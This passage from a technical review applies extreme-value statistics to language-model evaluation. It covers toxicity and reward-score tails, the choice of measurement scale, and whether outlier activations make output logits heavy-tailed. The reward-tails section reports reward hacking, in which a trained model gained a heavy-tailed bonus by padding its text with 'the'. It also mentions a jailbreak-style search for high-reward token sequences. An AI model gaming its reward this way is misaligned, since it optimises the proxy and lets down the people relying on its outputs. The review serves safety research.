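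The estimates also fail the paper's own sample-size check. The top 1% of 30,000 scores is about 300 exceedances, below the minimum of 500, and the interval widths match what the standard-error formula gives for about 300. The stability check cannot be completed either, because raising the threshold by two percentage points from the top 1% would put it above every score. Zhou nevertheless reports that the estimates pass the stability check.

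The plan fixed in advance was to use raw probabilities at the top 5%. Zhou reports choosing the top 1% after seeing the data, because it was the only one of the five thresholds where all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. The other four thresholds had enough exceedances, but the test rejected at least one model at each. The top 1% had too few exceedances, which may be part of the reason all four fits passed there.

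The remaining uncertainty makes forecasts imprecise. If σ is held fixed, the one-in-a-million score for Qwen2.5-3B could be anywhere from 5σ to 16σ above the threshold, based on the interval for its shape. With 1,570 exceedances and a shape estimate of zero, the range would narrow to between 7σ and 12σ.

### A score without a ceiling

To see whether the problems were specific to Detoxify, Zhou rescored the same completions by their mean token negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −log p over a completion's tokens, where p is the probability that the judge model, Qwen2.5-3B, gives each token. A high score means the text is improbable under the judge model, not necessarily harmful. The score is not capped at 1, so high values cannot bunch up at that limit.

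At the top 5%, the estimates of ξ were −0.35 for Qwen2.5-3B, −0.12 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for Mistral-Nemo. None of these estimates can be used to identify a model's tail type, because the Anderson–Darling test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model at the top 5%, 3% and 1%. If the distribution had fit, the estimates would have put the models in different tail types.

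Zhou attributes the poor fit to the highest-scoring text, which consists of JavaScript fragments, boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers. Each kind has its own distribution of scores, and one smooth curve does not describe the mixture. A single curve could also fit rare language model failures poorly if they arise in several unrelated ways.

### Why reward tails matter

A reward model gives each response a score that stands in for human approval. Developers commonly train a language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail when the errors in the reward have a heavy tail.

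Suppose the original rewards average zero, and training changes the model so that it earns a reward above some high level t with probability c/t. This raises the average reward by about c. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log(1/S(t)),

where S is the survival function of the original rewards. If the tail is exponential, log(1/S(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the penalty does not shrink as t rises. If the tail is heavier than that, the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the penalty falls towards zero. The model can then gain as much reward as it likes at almost no cost, and if the extreme rewards are errors, its responses get no better.

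Kwa and colleagues trained a small model with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared, and the model ended up filling its text with "the". Picking the best of n responses is less vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the reward from this method grows only as a power of log n, even for some tails heavier than exponential.

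Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Their heavy tails include the lognormal, which is Gumbel-type (ξ = 0), as well as power laws (ξ > 0). A light tail in their sense therefore rules out a power law, but a heavy tail could be of either type.

### The Hill estimator

One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which dates from 1975. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ …, and take the k highest. The estimate is

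ξ = (1/k) · Σ log(Xᵢ / Xₖ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to k.

If scores X follow an exact power law above a threshold u, a score above u also exceeds u·e^z with probability e^(−z/ξ). For scores above u, ln(X/u) is therefore exponentially distributed with mean ξ, and its sample average estimates ξ.

The Hill estimate can never be negative, because every Xᵢ in the sum is at least as large as Xₖ₊₁, which makes every logarithm zero or more. Even bounded and Gumbel-type tails give a positive number. At the top 1%, the estimate is about 0.18 for exponential scores starting at zero and about 0.13 for standard Gaussian scores, although the true ξ is zero in both cases. These values shrink only slowly as the threshold rises. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026) also predicts that Hill-type methods will perform poorly on Gumbel and Weibull tails.

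The Hill estimate also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every exponential score leaves the tail type unchanged but cuts the estimate from the top 1% of scores from 0.18 to about 0.06. This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons between responses, because their zero point is arbitrary and only differences in reward are meaningful.

The Hill estimate's usual standard error, ξ/√k, does not reflect these problems. At ξ = 0.2 it is one-sixth of the generalized Pareto estimate's standard error, so a Hill estimate can look precise even when it is badly biased.

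### Were the reward scores light-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, which are closer to real use than random tokens.

The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked roughly normal. For the Llama texts, a plot of the scores against an exponential distribution also bent toward a lighter tail, and the Hill estimates never settled as the threshold changed, although they should for a power law.

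Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Hill estimate at high thresholds was about 0.20, which would match a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. But exponential scores can give nearly the same estimate, so the researchers were right to call the result ambiguous.

Kwa and colleagues then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, using a method developed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. Using that sequence for 1% of responses would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for so much divergence. The search therefore found no sign of the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that a heavy tail would make possible. But it covered a tiny share of the possible sequences,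 and they say they cannot rule out a heavy tail elsewhere.

The evidence, mainly the plots on realistic text, favours light tails for these two models. The theorem concerns the errors, and the evidence about those is less direct, because a light-tailed reward makes light-tailed errors likely but doesn't guarantee them. The researchers also judged the plots by eye and did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution.

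### Newer measurements of reward and safety scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied the Hill formula to 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. They scaled each reward r to lie between 0 and 1 and used the gap below the ceiling, 1 − r, instead of r. If the chance of a gap smaller than g is proportional to g^(1/κ) as g approaches 0, the formula estimates κ, and the tail index of the reward is −κ.

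Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many responses score near the maximum. In standard terms this is a bounded tail. Their method can't return a positive ξ, just as the ordinary Hill estimator can't return a negative one, so the sign is an assumption in both cases. They set a tuning constant to the median estimate of κ, which was 0.1 for these prompts and suggests a typical ξ of about −0.1. The estimates varied widely between prompts and also depend on where one sets the maximum.

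Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, tested nine families of distributions on scores from six recent reward models. For incorrect answers scored by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, a normal distribution passed the Anderson–Darling test on 9% of mathematics problems. Allowing heavier tails with a Student-t distribution left the pass rate at 9%, while allowing asymmetry with a skewed normal raised it to 41%.

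That is only mild evidence for light tails, because the test covers the whole distribution and most of the data lie far from the upper end. The published fit statistics also imply that each fit to incorrect answers used only about 300 responses, although 10,000 per problem were available. Only about three of those 300 would be in the top 1%.

Yano and colleagues also show that selection by reward can fail without a heavy tail. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both Gaussian and the incorrect answers' scores vary more, the highest score among enough responses will usually belong to an incorrect answer, even if correct answers score better on average. Incorrect answers had the larger score variance in 16 of 18 comparisons.

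Recent work with safety classifiers mostly reports quantiles. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) scores responses to 700 harmful prompts with a moderation model and gives quantiles up to the 99th percentile. Only seven prompts lie above that level, far too few to estimate a tail index. Even a good estimate might not apply to other prompts, because Eshra and colleagues found that the probability of extremely long responses varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution.

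Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that no finite pool of responses, however well fitted, can rule out a heavy-tailed component that matters only beyond the size of the pool. For example, if one completion in 100,000 comes from a separate heavy-tailed source, a sample of 30,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. On real responses scored by learned reward models, they found few cases where picking from more candidates made the result worse, all of them in code generation. But the public data they used had only 32 responses per prompt.

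### Reporting the worst tenth instead

One response to these difficulties is to stop estimating the tail's shape. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compares models by tail value at risk, the average score of the worst-scoring fraction of outputs. With 30,000 completions, the worst tenth contains 3,000 scores, which can be averaged without fitting a curve.

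Nitsure and colleagues compute the average at every percentile, rather than only for the worst tenth, the level Zhou chose. One model ranks clearly above another if its average is better at every percentile. In their example, Flan-T5 came close to last on this measure but sixth by average win rate, which gives less weight to its worst outputs. Zhou recommends this approach for the toxicity scores because ξ added nothing there beyond what the worst tenth had shown.

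The method can compare failures that a test already contains, but it cannot forecast rarer ones. In a generalized Pareto tail with shape ξ and scale σ, scores above the threshold exceed it by σ/(1 − ξ) on average. If the worst tenth of scores starts at the same threshold for two models, one with ξ = 0 and σ = 1 and the other with ξ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8, their worst-tenth averages are equal. But their one-in-a-million scores lie 11.5 and 36 units above that threshold, respectively.

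## Does the choice of scale decide the answer?

Researchers disagree about tail type partly because they express their scores on different scales. Jones and colleagues fit elicitation scores, Feng and colleagues fit probabilities, and Zhou fits both probabilities and log-odds. A tail index describes a score on one scale, and a nonlinear transformation of the score can change the index.

Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, give an example from the North Sea. Weekly maxima of significant wave height, a measure of how rough the sea is, gave ξ = −0.12, which implies an upper limit. The drag force on an offshore structure depends on the square of that height, and the squared heights gave ξ = 0.11, which implies no limit. Both fits used the same waves, and neither 95% interval included zero.

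### One tail on five scales

Suppose that, for small y, the share of queries with elicitation probability p within y of 1 is C·y^β, as it is for a Beta distribution. The last column of the table gives this population's tail index on each scale.

| Scale | Formula | When p is tiny | When p is near 1 | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p | p | p | −1/β |
| Log-probability | log p | log p | about −(1−p) | −1/β |
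| Log-odds | log(p/(1−p)) | about log p | about −log(1−p) | 0 |
| Elicitation score ψ | −log(−log p) | −log(−log p) | about −log(1−p) | 0 |
| Odds | p/(1−p) | about p | about 1/(1−p) | +1/β |

The zeros follow by substitution. Near p = 1, a query's log-odds exceed l when 1−p is below about e^(−l), so the share of such queries is C·e^(−βl), an exponential tail. ψ also has an exponential tail. The odds exceed x when 1−p is below about 1/x, so their tail is a power law, C·x^(−β).

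With β = 2 and C = 1, one query in 100 has p above 0.9, one in 10,000 has p above 0.99, and one in a million has p above 0.999. The odds at these levels are 9, 99 and 999, and the log-odds are 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. A fit to the far tail would correctly give ξ = −0.5 for the probabilities (Weibull-type), 0 for the log-odds (Gumbel-type) and +0.5 for the odds (Fréchet-type).

So near 1, a Beta tail and a Gumbel-tail line in ψ describe the same tail, with β equal to the steepness of the line. The exponential and bounded readings of the evidence therefore do not conflict there.

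Different scales can give conflicting answers at small p. For example, if p follows a Beta distribution with β = 10 and an α so small that few queries have p above 10⁻⁶, the plot of log S against ψ has a slope of −10 near p = 1 but only about −1.3 at p = 10⁻⁶. A line fitted to the flatter part would greatly overestimate the highest probabilities.

Disagreement about whether p has a ceiling below 1 also doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If no query can have p above 0.1, for example, no query can have log-odds above −2.2 or an elicitation score above −0.83. If the distribution of p is Beta-like near that ceiling, the tail is Weibull-type with the same ξ on all five scales. Only a ceiling at exactly 1 disappears on the log-odds scale.

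### How local shape changes

Real samples reveal local shape, which also depends on the scale. Let h = S/f for a score X, so that the local shape of X is the derivative of h. Now let Y = g(X), where g is increasing. The survival function has the same value at corresponding points, but the density is divided by g′, so S/f becomes h·g′. Differentiating with respect to Y gives

local shape of Y = local shape of X + h·g″/g′.

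Wadsworth and colleagues derived this formula. For squared wave heights, the added term is h divided by the height. They estimated this term at 0.23, which accounts for the change from −0.12 to 0.11.

They also proved that raising a positive score to a positive power cannot change a limiting ξ that is zero or negative. The two wave estimates therefore cannot both be limiting values, though both can accurately describe the tail's local shape. Log-odds and ψ, however, can change the limit because they move the upper end from 1 to infinity.

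To go from log-odds l to probability, use p = 1/(1 + e^(−l)). The first derivative is p(1−p) and the second is p(1−p)(1−2p), so their ratio is 1−2p. This gives

ξ_p = ξ_l + h(1−2p),

where ξ_p and ξ_l are the local shapes on the two scales and h is measured on the log-odds scale. If log-odds are exponential with scale 1, then ξ_l = 0 and h = 1 everywhere. The local shape of the probabilities is then close to +1 while p is small, zero at p = 0.5 and close to −1 near p = 1.

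### The contradictory toxicity fits

This pattern resembles Zhou's fits to raw toxicity probabilities, which gave ξ near +1 at the top 5% and near −1 for Mistral-Nemo at the top 1%. Zhou attributes both results to the bounded range of the scores. The formula suggests a different cause for the positive values. Zhou's paper does not give this explanation, but the published score levels allow a partial check.

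In the pilot, the worst tenth of Qwen2.5-3B's scores averaged about 0.02. Half of those scores lie above the top-5% threshold, so the threshold must be below about 0.04. Mistral-Nemo's worst-tenth average was at most 2.8 times as high, so its threshold is below about 0.12. At such low scores, 1−2p is between roughly 0.8 and 1, so an h near 1 would produce estimates close to those Zhou found. The ceiling is too far from these thresholds to matter, and it would lower ξ rather than raise it.

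The size of h is harder to check because the published tables give ξ without the fitted scale, but Mistral-Nemo's highest scores provide some evidence. Of the scores above its top-1% threshold, 14% were above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95. Those two levels are 0.75 apart in log-odds, so h there is about 0.75/log(14/9), or 1.7. With some 300 scores above the threshold, the 95% range is roughly 1.1 to 3.4. With Zhou's log-odds estimate of −0.18, the formula gives a local shape of about −1.6 for probabilities between 0.9 and 0.95.

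The fitted value of −1.01 is less extreme, partly because the fit also covers much lower scores. The worst-tenth average implies that the top-1% threshold was no higher than about 0.5, where 1−2p is zero or positive. The local shape therefore changed sign, or nearly did, within the range of a single fit. Likelihood fits also fail when the shape is below −1, because the generalized Pareto density then rises without limit at its upper end.

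A shape (ξ) of exactly −1 means scores are spread evenly up to the ceiling. An even spread from 0.29 to 1 would put 14% of exceedances above 0.9 and 7% above 0.95, close to the reported shares. The estimate is therefore a reasonable rough description of those scores, though Zhou calls it spurious. Exponential log-odds with a scale of 1 would also imply ξ = −1 for the probabilities in the limit.

Differences between scores are compressed near the ceiling of 1. Three of Mistral-Nemo's completions (a fictional threat, a football rant and a quoted argument) scored between 0.9951 and 0.9978. On the log-odds scale they span 0.8, as much as the gap between scores of 0.003 and 0.0067.

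### The Gumbel-tail line on other scales

The line that Jones and colleagues fit has a negative slope a, so write its steepness as |a|. Since ψ = −log(−log p), the line log S = −|a|ψ + b is the same statement as

S = e^b · (−log p)^|a|.

On the log-probability scale, this is a bounded tail that ends at log p = 0, with ξ = −1/|a| all along the line. To convert to probability, use p = e^(log p), for which g″/g′ = 1. On the log-probability scale, h = (−log p)/|a|, so

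ξ_p = (−log p − 1)/|a|.

At p = 10⁻⁶ with |a| = 10, this equals (13.8 − 1)/10 = 1.28. It is positive until p reaches 1/e (about 0.37) and negative above that, reaching −0.1 at p = 1. The table gives the local shape of the same line on each scale.

| Scale | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Log-probability | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
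| Log-odds | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Elicitation score ψ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odds | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Someone who fitted raw probabilities around 10⁻⁶ would report an extremely heavy power-law tail in data that follow the Gumbel-tail line perfectly.

Log-odds and ψ are nearly interchangeable close to p = 1, but at small p log-odds are almost the same as log p. For most rare failures, an exponential tail in log-odds is therefore not equivalent to a straight line in ψ. If log-odds are exponential with scale 1, the slope of log S against ψ is about −14 at p = 10⁻⁶, about −5 at p = 0.01 and −1 near p = 1. A line fitted at the low end would be too steep at higher p and would underestimate the worst queries. Zhou's finding of roughly exponential log-odds therefore doesn't directly support the Gumbel-tail method.

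### When the types agree

Switching between probability and log-odds does not always change the limiting type. If the log-odds are Gaussian, both scales are of Gumbel type. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* shows that h for a standard Gaussian shrinks roughly as 1/x. The term h(1−2p) therefore goes to zero, and so do both local shapes.

They do so very slowly. The table assumes Gaussian log-odds with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2.

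| Rarity of the query | p | Local shape of log-odds | Local shape of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.21 | −0.13 | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.97 | −0.04 | −0.42 |
| One in a trillion | 0.9997 | −0.02 | −0.30 |

Even at one in a trillion, the probabilities look clearly Weibull-type. The same reasoning applies to the log-normal baseline, which assumes Gaussian elicitation scores.

Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, developed an estimator for the ceiling of Gumbel-type distributions that have one. Earlier methods assumed ξ < 0 and could place the ceiling below the highest observed value, whereas theirs always places it above. A similar method could help test for a ceiling on p without assuming a Beta-like tail.

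If log-odds had a power-law tail, they would have an ordinary tail type, but the probabilities would have none. The h of the log-odds would grow without limit, so ξ_p would fall towards minus infinity and p would belong to no domain of attraction. The odds would belong to none either, because they would have what Wadsworth and colleagues call a super-heavy tail.

### What survives a change of scale

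All five scales put queries in the same order, so the one-in-a-million query is the same on each, and its score can be converted from any scale to any other. The share of queries above a given level also stays the same if the level is converted too. The formula that Angell and colleagues use for worst-query risk therefore gives the same result on every scale.

Some confidence intervals also convert between scales. Belzile and Davison recommend intervals based on the profile likelihood, which keep every value that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. If such an interval for a forecast runs from L to U on the ψ scale, converting L and U gives the interval for p. Intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" don't convert this way, and they can be badly wrong for extremes. Belzile and Davison estimated that the typical largest daily rainfall in 50 years at a Venezuelan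 airport was 148 mm, with a profile interval from 109 to 247 mm, and a symmetric interval would have left out much of the upper risk.

The tail index depends on whether scores are measured as probabilities or log-odds. The ranking of models by their average score can also depend on the scale, even if only the worst tenth of scores are averaged. Suppose one model's two worst scores are both probabilities of 0.1, and another's are 0.001 and 0.3. The second model has the higher average probability but the lower average log-odds.

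### Why forecasts still differ

Forecasts of quantiles depend on the scale used for the fit, even though the quantiles themselves convert exactly between scales. A generalized Pareto fit requires the tail's local shape to be constant, and a shape that is constant on one scale usually changes on another. Fits on two scales are therefore different models of the unseen tail, and converting one fit's interval to the other scale does not make it match the other fit's interval.

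The earlier worked example shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Its test of 1,000 queries had log p = −20 at the top 1% and −16 at the top 0.1%. The table shows the results of assuming an exponential tail through those two points on each of three scales.

| Scale with an exponential tail | p for one query in 100,000 | p for one query in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
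| Elicitation score ψ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |
| Log-odds | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9997 |

All three rows assume ξ = 0 and match the test data exactly, but the worst query in a billion is almost harmless in the first row and almost certain to succeed in the last. Saying that the tail is exponential therefore doesn't give a usable forecast unless the scale is also specified.

Estimating ξ separately on each scale reduces such differences but does not remove them. The wave study used separate estimates, and the level exceeded about once in 100 years came out at 14.7 metres from the heights and 16.3 metres from the squared heights, converted back to metres. The gap was wider for longer periods.

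Wadsworth and colleagues propose treating the scale as unknown. They transform a positive score x to (x^λ − 1)/λ, or to log x when λ = 0, and estimate λ together with the tail, so the forecast includes uncertainty about the scale. They tested this on 100,000 simulated values from the positive half of a Gaussian, choosing the extremes in three ways. The intervals from the standard fit missed the true extreme levels in two cases and barely covered them in the third, while the intervals from the model that estimates λ contained them in all three.

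Their method could suit elicitation probabilities. With x = 1/(−log p), setting λ = −1 gives the log-probability apart from a constant, λ = 0 gives ψ, and λ = 1 gives nearly the odds when p is close to 1. But the data must contain enough information to estimate λ. In the simulation, the estimate was much more uncertain with the 1,000 largest values than with the roughly 8,000 values above a lower threshold. The Gumbel-tail method fits only ten scores, far too few to show whether ψ is the right scale for extrapolation.

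## Do outlier activations make output logits heavy-tailed?

A few activations in language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu cite these outliers as a sign of heavy-tailed structure and model activations with a Student-t distribution instead of a Gaussian. If the outliers also gave the output logits heavy tails, rare failures could be far more common than a Gaussian forecast implies.

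Outlier activations are weak evidence that output logits are heavy-tailed, because the largest outliers hardly change from input to input and most of them disappear before the model computes its output. Outliers that do vary could still make logits look heavy-tailed over the range a test covers, but no study appears to have measured whether they do.

### Two kinds of outlier

A language model represents each token as a vector, with one number per dimension, and each layer updates these vectors. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers et al. (2022) looked for dimensions with unusually large values, because such values cause large rounding errors when a model runs in 8-bit arithmetic. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value had a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. Values in other dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5.

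Their models had up to 13 billion parameters, and none had more than seven outlier dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the most common outlier had a median value of −7. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the median was −58, and half the values were between −63 and −45. Six of that model's seven outlier dimensions always had the same sign.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of outlier, which occurs at only a few token positions. They call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. None fall in the outlier dimensions under the 2022 definition.

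The table shows how much some of these activations varied across 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each.

| Model | Activation | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Largest | 2,556.8 | 141.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Second largest | −1,507.0 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Median size | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Largest | −1,277.5 | 14.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Second largest | −787.8 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Median size | −0.3 | 0.6 |

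The largest activations vary by only 1% to 6% of their mean, but in absolute terms they still vary much more than ordinary activations, so the researchers tested whether this variation matters. Fixing these activations at their means left LLaMA2-7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, unchanged at 5.47 on WikiText. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text. The model's predictions therefore depend on these activations but depend little on their variation, at least on average. Because perplexity is averaged over ordinary text, it could miss an effect on one input in a million.

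Some of this constancy follows from the architecture. In these models, a position cannot use information from later positions, so the first token's activations depend only on that token. Many models begin every input with the same special token, so the massive activations there are identical for every input. But the logits for the next token come from the last position, which usually has no massive activations.

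Some newer models have even larger peaks. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 open models on the same 5,000 texts and found maxima from the hundreds in Qwen3.5 to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. For four of the models, they repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts, and the standard deviation of the maximum was at most 10.1% of its mean. If each text's peak followed a power law with ξ = 0.2, that figure would typically be roughly 20%, even though the subsets overlap. The comparison is rough because there were only five repeats per model, but it gives no sign of a heavy tail across texts.

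### Large values and heavy tails

A coordinate can be large on every input, or moderate on most inputs and extreme on a few. Only the second pattern is a heavy tail across inputs, which is the kind that matters for a forecast. Pooling the values of all coordinates into one sample hides the difference.

Take 512 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero, of which 511 have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100. A common measure of tail weight is kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square (for values with mean zero). It equals 3 for a Gaussian. For the pooled values it is

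3 · [(511 + 100⁴)/512] / [(511 + 100²)/512]² ≈ 1,390.

The Hill estimator is equally misleading. Applied to the largest 1% of the pooled absolute values, it gives ξ of about 0.7, which would indicate a very heavy power-law tail, even though no coordinate in the example is heavy-tailed.

Conversely, pooled kurtosis can be close to the Gaussian value of 3 even when one coordinate is heavy-tailed. Suppose 512 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, and one follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom while the rest are Gaussian. The Student-t coordinate has a power-law tail and a kurtosis of 9, but the pooled kurtosis is 3.01.

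Parulekar and Liu whiten the activations before fitting their model. Whitening would turn the first example into 512 standard Gaussians with no outlier, so a heavy tail in whitened activations must come from something other than the difference in scale.

### The ceiling on an output logit

Massive activations mostly disappear before the output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models, where each layer has two blocks. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 adds them and block 62 cancels them. In Llama 3 8B, the cancellation happens in the last block. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also describes these outliers as fading in the final layers.

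The model then normalizes the final activation vector h. Llama and Qwen use a method called RMSNorm, which divides h by its length and multiplies it by √d:

h̃ = √d · h/‖h‖.

Next, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain gᵢ and takes the inner product with the token's own vector w. Writing v for the gain-weighted token vector, with coordinates gᵢwᵢ, the output logit is z = v · h̃. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

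|z| ≤ √d · ‖v‖.

Some models use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the vector's mean and may add a fixed vector afterwards. The fixed vector, if present, adds a constant to each token's logit, and the rest of the logit has the same bound.

Output logits therefore have a finite maximum, which rules out a Fréchet-type limit. This would hold even if there were infinitely many possible prompts. Each block in this design receives a normalized vector and can add only a limited amount, so even massive activations inside the model cannot have a true power-law tail.

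The ceiling on the logit may be too far out to affect anything a developer observes. If the normalized vectors point evenly in all directions, the logit's standard deviation is ‖v‖ and the ceiling is √d standard deviations from the mean, or 22.6 for 512 dimensions and 64 for 4,096. The limiting tail is Weibull-type with ξ = −2/(d − 1), or −0.004 for 512 dimensions. At 512 dimensions, the one-in-a-billion logit is 5.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 6.0 for an exact Gaussian.

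Real activations are not spread evenly across all directions, so the logits could follow a heavier-tailed distribution over a wide range before reaching their upper bound. A Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom exceeds 22.6 standard deviations with a probability of about one in two million, and 64 standard deviations with a probability of about one in 400 million. Logits could therefore appear to follow a power law throughout any realistic test even if they are bounded.

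### How a varying outlier could fatten the tail

Normalization can also create a heavier tail, because one large coordinate changes the scale of all the others. Suppose the 512 Gaussian coordinates from the first example are a model's final activations, and call the outlier's value X. After normalization it becomes approximately

√512 · X/√(X² + 511).

On about two-thirds of inputs, X is large enough that the normalized outlier has a magnitude between 20 and 22.6, close to its maximum. The normalized outlier therefore behaves almost like a variable with two equally likely values. Its kurtosis is about 1.1, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so a logit that depends mainly on this coordinate has a lighter tail than a Gaussian.

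Dividing the other coordinates by the same length gives them heavier tails, because it shrinks them when X is large and leaves them almost full size when X is near zero. A logit that depends only on these coordinates has a kurtosis of about 7.3. The table compares its upper tail with those of three other distributions.

| Distance above the mean | Gaussian | Logit in the example | Laplace | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom |
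|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 standard deviations | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 12 standard deviations | 2 × 10⁻³³ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

At 6 standard deviations, the logit's tail is about as heavy as that of a Laplace or Student-t distribution, even though all its input activations are Gaussian. Further out, the tail falls much faster because the other coordinates cannot grow beyond full size. A fit to moderately rare inputs could therefore suggest a power law and greatly overestimate the tail beyond them.

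This effect requires an outlier whose size varies a lot between inputs. If X were always 100, the other coordinates would shrink by a constant factor of about 4.5 and stay Gaussian. If X varied by 5.5% around its mean, as the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B does, the kurtosis of the other coordinates would rise only from 3 to about 3.04.

The effect is more plausible in the small models that Parulekar and Liu studied, because their variance plots, which use activations from just before the final normalization, show a few dimensions varying far more across inputs than the rest. But the plots don't show each dimension's mean, and a dimension with a mean much larger than its standard deviation would have little effect. A simple check would be whether inputs with extreme logits have unusually short activation vectors before normalization.

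### Models without large outliers

Several design changes reduce a model's outlier activations, so researchers can compare logit tails with and without the outliers. Most of these changes affect attention, the step in which each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. The weights must add up to 1, even when a part of the model has nothing useful to add at a position. In that case, most of the weight often goes to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink.

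*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) changes the attention formula so that attention weights can be exactly zero, which lowers both the maximum activation and the kurtosis. The lower kurtosis doesn't show that any coordinate's tail became lighter, because removing a coordinate that is always large also lowers the kurtosis of values pooled across coordinates.

A model can predict text at least as well without huge activations. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of attention by learned numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. In models with 15 billion parameters, this reduced the maximum activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94, and the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

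Attention sinks can remain after massive activations shrink. When Qiu and colleagues placed the gate earlier in the attention step, the maximum activation fell to 125, but the first token still got 29.7% of the attention. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports a similar result for V-scale, a change to training that suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place.

Massive activations also seem to switch on at a threshold more than they vary along a smooth heavy tail. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single input channel to one feed-forward network controls whether a token develops massive activations, which appear in the network's output when the channel's value passes a certain level. Across tokens, this would tend to produce two groups of values, one ordinary and one very large, which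 a single generalized Pareto curve would describe badly.

None of these studies compares the tails of output logits. Qiu and colleagues released their models, so others could make this comparison by running the same prompts through the gated and ungated versions.

### Attention logits and capped output logits

Papers on training often report a "maximum logit" that refers to attention logits, not output logits. An attention logit determines how much weight one position gives another. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest attention logit keeps growing during training and can destabilize it.

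Moonshot AI addressed this problem in its Kimi K2 model (2025) with a method called QK-Clip. An attention step has parallel parts called heads, each with its own weights. During training, QK-Clip scales down the weights of any head whose largest attention logit exceeds a threshold, which Moonshot set at 100. Large attention logits are not always a fault, though. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports attention logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measured on 24 prompts, with 26 to 28 heads above 100. Constant terms in the model's weights produced these values, and the heads were attention sinks.

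Heavy-tailed attention logits would not directly make the output logits heavy-tailed. The model converts attention logits into weights between 0 and 1, so an extreme value can at most put all the weight on one position. QK-Clip therefore does not directly limit output logits.

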